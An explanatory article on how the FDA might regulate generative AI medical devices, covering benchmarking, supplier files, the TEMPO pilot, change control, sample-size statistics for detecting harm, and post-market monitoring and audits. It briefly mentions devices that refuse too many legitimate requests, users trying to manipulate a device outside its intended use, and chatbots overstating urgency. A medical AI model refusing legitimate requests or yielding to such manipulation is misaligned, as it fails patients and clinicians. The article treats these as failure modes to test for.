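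Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the device, expressing uncertainty, and calculating doses. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also do badly. For clinical confirmation, the maker could run the device on past patients' data, or in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff. The maker could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA doesn't expect every device to need one.

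Makers would test the final product, not just the underlying model, so the tests could catch faults that a wrapper adds, such as a restrictive answer format. Automated tests are also good at finding rare lapses. If a lapse happens once in 1,000 conversations, simulating 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing it.

Someone then has to find the lapse in 3,000 transcripts. The FDA might accept a language model as the grader if that model is independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's model. That may not be enough, because a grader from another company could easily share the device's bias. In the psychiatric test described earlier, all 15 chatbots tended to overstate urgency.

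The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks and dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that a device may not have. Lenz raises the more basic problem that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should set the passing score. One option in the paper is to compare the device with a median clinician. That might be a generous standard of care for a patient who can't get an appointment, but it would be a poor one for software that a specialist uses as a second opinion.

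### Files on foundation models

A small developer often can't describe the model inside its product, because another company built it. The FDA therefore asks whether suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. With a supplier's permission, device makers could refer to its file in their own submissions without seeing the contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can keep its recipe secret from the drug company but not from the FDA.

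According to Hall Render, a file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks, and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The files could save a lot of repeated work, perhaps $10 million worth in the earlier example of 200 wrappers. But most of that saving would go to the device makers and the FDA, while the supplier would have to prepare the file and document its model's failures. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Large customers could demand a file in their contracts, but a small developer with a sleep app lacks the bargaining power to do so.

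The FDA's reviewers also see a file only through a submission. If a supplier reported that its model misses some asthma emergencies, the FDA could check every reviewed device that uses the model, but it wouldn't know which unreviewed wellness apps use it.

### Who should answer for the errors

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies commented.

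Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association called in a statement for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Before Vaidya's paper came out, the American Hospital Association had asked the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources to do that monitoring, as 24x7 reported in *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

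These comments count against part of the grid. A supervised device gets a milder position than an autonomous one because a clinician can stop its mistakes. If clinicians say they aren't equipped to evaluate the device, the FDA shouldn't give the developer much credit for clinician supervision unless a test shows that clinicians catch the device's mistakes.

Some patient advocates want to go further than the grid. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health. This would cover products that people use for health even though their makers describe them differently, but it would also subject a huge number of products to oversight.

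Developers disagree about how much they need new rules. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper and warned that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or a hasty reaction to bad actors. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the trade association AdvaMed argued the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

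### The TEMPO pilot

Through its TEMPO pilot, the FDA is already letting a few devices reach patients while their makers gather evidence. The agency asks applicants for data showing that the device is "adequately safe" and for reasons to expect a benefit, so Yesil Science was a little unfair to describe the pilot as supplying generative AI to patients first and proving its safety later. It is mainly proof of effectiveness that can wait. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for their uses in the pilot.

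The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets these conditions for entry:

- The maker is based in the United States and keeps its quality records there.
- The product is legally a device, is close to ready for use, and has no authorisation for the use in question.
- Patients use it alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, for a listed condition such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression or anxiety.
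- It has no potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare.
- The maker offers it through ACCESS, a Medicare payment model whose first group of participants started in July 2026.

The FDA plans to accept about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It may choose not to enforce the rules on premarket authorisation and investigational devices for these participants. They have to collect data on real patients, and are expected to register their devices and eventually apply for authorisation. Interim reports might come every six months. Selling the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS would still require authorisation. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that patients must give enhanced consent.

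By August 21, 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

| Company | Product | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI guidance, also an aid in screening for diabetes | No excluded conditions |
| Cadence | Tool for managing high blood pressure | Use within ACCESS |
| SonderMind | App for adults with moderate depression or anxiety | Only alongside therapy or medication; not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD |
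| Limbic | Cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent | Clinician oversight; English speakers only; several excluded conditions |

TEMPO depends on sorting too, because officials must decide that a device poses no serious risk before they have the data. This looks hardest for the two mental-health products. SonderMind excludes some conditions, according to MedTech Dive, but a user with moderate depression can become suicidal after signing up. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for a mental-health condition, when its advisers discussed such products in November 2025. Mondaq also reports that the advisers recommended well-controlled randomised trials with long follow-up.

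The FDA asks TEMPO applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list doesn't mention a control group. Many people with depression improve over time anyway, so the pilot could easily produce encouraging results without showing whether the app helped. A fairer test would give all eligible patients the app, half of them immediately and the rest three months later.

### Planned changes and expiry dates

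A device may change after it passes its tests, so makers can get later changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them. The plans work best when the maker can be specific. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its program every quarter and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the original.

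Generative AI is harder to plan for. Hall Render notes that makers may be unable to specify changes to models, prompts and guardrails fully in advance, and a supplier may change the model without the maker's involvement. The FDA is considering controls ranging from notes in the maker's quality records to official permission before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

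The paper sensibly proposes comparing each later version of a device with the original's test results. Suppose a device recognises 95% of emergencies, and each new version may be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. Ten updates could lower the rate to 85% without any update failing its test. Metal-on-metal hips went through a similar series of comparisons with recent predecessors. If every version had to come within one point of the original, the rate could never fall below 94%, apart from errors in the testing.

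Under a stricter approach, an authorisation would expire unless the maker supplied evidence by a set date. TEMPO comes close, because the FDA discusses a timetable for the marketing submission with each participant, but its published terms include no automatic end date. If expiry were automatic, a delay by officials would end the permission instead of extending it. This would have helped with the metal-on-metal hips, which stayed on the lighter route for decades while the FDA put off a decision.

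Expiry also has drawbacks. A small company might lose a useful product because it couldn't afford a study, and officials would find it hard to withdraw a product that thousands of patients relied on. A date is also a poor measure of evidence, since a product with 500 users after two years has hardly been tested. Regulators would do better to cap the number of users until the maker has shown that the product is safe. The cap would have to be high enough for the data to reveal a problem.

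### How many users it takes to see a harm

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in a comparison group suffer some injury within a year, and that a new device doubles this to 2 in 1,000. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the device is harmless, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The answer is about 23,500 people in each group. A product that gained 1,000 users a month would take almost two years to reach that number, plus a year to follow up the last of them.

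| Rate without the device | Rate with the device | People needed in each group | Extra people injured among the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 431,000 | 86 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 |

Detecting a doubled risk takes about 24 extra injuries. A rarer injury requires monitoring more users, but the number of extra injuries stays the same. That may be acceptable for a rash, but a regulator that relies on this kind of monitoring to detect a doubled risk of death is in effect accepting about 24 additional deaths before it can do so.

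These figures assume complete records. If only 5% of injuries are recorded, the study needs about 470,000 people in each group, and about 470 extra users will be injured. If doctors report injuries more readily for one group than for the other, the comparison will be biased, and adding more users can't fix that.

A comparison group may also be hard to find, since people who choose a depression app differ from people who don't. About 9,900 users would be enough if the normal injury rate were known exactly, but it rarely is. Checking the accumulating data five times at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level, raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so a maker that wants early warnings needs a stricter threshold and somewhat more users.

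### Errors that monitoring can catch in time

Makers can find problems much sooner by counting errors instead of injuries. The FDA's paper describes three ways to do this: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual declines in performance. To detect a rise in the share of bad answers from 2% to 4%, reviewers need about 1,140 conversations from before the change and the same number from after it. At five minutes per conversation, each set takes about 95 hours to review.

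Random samples are less useful for rare dangerous situations. If one conversation in 20 involves an emergency, reviewers would have to read 8,600 conversations with each version of a chatbot to find the 430 emergencies needed to detect a drop from 95% to 90% in the share it recognizes. A filter that picks out mentions of chest pain or self-harm would save most of that work, but it would miss emergencies that users describe in unusual words.

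Monitoring works well for errors that are frequent, appear quickly and cause reversible harm. For example, if an update raises the share of users whom a chatbot sends to emergency departments from 10% to 20%, comparing about 200 conversations from before the update with 200 from after it would usually reveal the change, and the maker could restore the old version that day. Repeating the benchmark every night could catch some bad updates from a supplier before they reached many patients.

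Monitoring after release works badly for a heart-risk score whose mistakes lead to heart attacks years later, or for a program that misses tumours at hospitals that never learn the final diagnosis. It also gives little warning of a fault in a shared model that makes 200 products fail in the same week. Rare fatal errors are the worst case, because monitoring can detect them only through the deaths they cause.

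The main problem with trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards is that patients may be harmed before a fault is found. Innolitics, which helps companies build and clear such devices, strongly supports the trade. It argues, correctly, that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. The trade is reasonable for moderate, reversible harms, but much less so near the severe end of the grid. Lenz adds that the FDA has long said it might accept data collected after sale in place of some earlier evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

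Who does the monitoring also matters, because a company has less reason to look for faults nobody has noticed than to fix those that annoy its customers. The technology trade group CTA has told the FDA that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative AI tools, or how. The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because each company would have judged its own monitoring plan. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she nonetheless expects the agency to rely heavily on companies for updates.

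### Registers and audits of exempt products

None of this monitoring covers products unknown to the FDA. The FDA generally expects even TEMPO participants to register their devices, and it publishes their names and excluded conditions. The developer of a wellness chatbot that has similar conversations with far more people doesn't have to tell the agency that the product exists.

A register could be short. If each entry listed the product, its purpose, its approximate number of users and the model it uses, officials could use injury reports to estimate rough injury rates. They could also find every product that uses a faulty model and combine complaints that look trivial to each seller. The FDA could require entries from makers that benefit from its enforcement discretion, but only Congress could require them for software that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

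With a register, officials could audit products at random, including those nobody has complained about. In the invented example, developers' changes raised the number of hazardous products on the exemption track from 8 of 872 to 24 of 888. Suppose officials audit 100 exempt products a year and recognise every hazard. They would find three or more hazardous products about half the time after the change, compared with about 5% of the time before it. One year of audits might therefore miss the increase, but a few years of audits would probably detect it.

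The audits would be fairly cheap because they wouldn't delay products already on sale. At $100,000 each, 100 audits would cost $10 million, while the sorting rule's decline in the example added $156 million in preventable harm and review costs. Audits are much worse at finding individual hazards, since 100 of them would miss about 21 of the 24 hazardous products.

Officials could find more hazards by auditing some products more often than others. If the chance of an audit rose gradually across the FDA's grid, a developer would gain little by rewording its product's description to move it slightly. That would make the cutoff for review less abrupt, which the Chamber's proposal can't do. Some audits would still have to be purely random, because a dangerous product with a harmless description will be in one of the lowest-risk squares.
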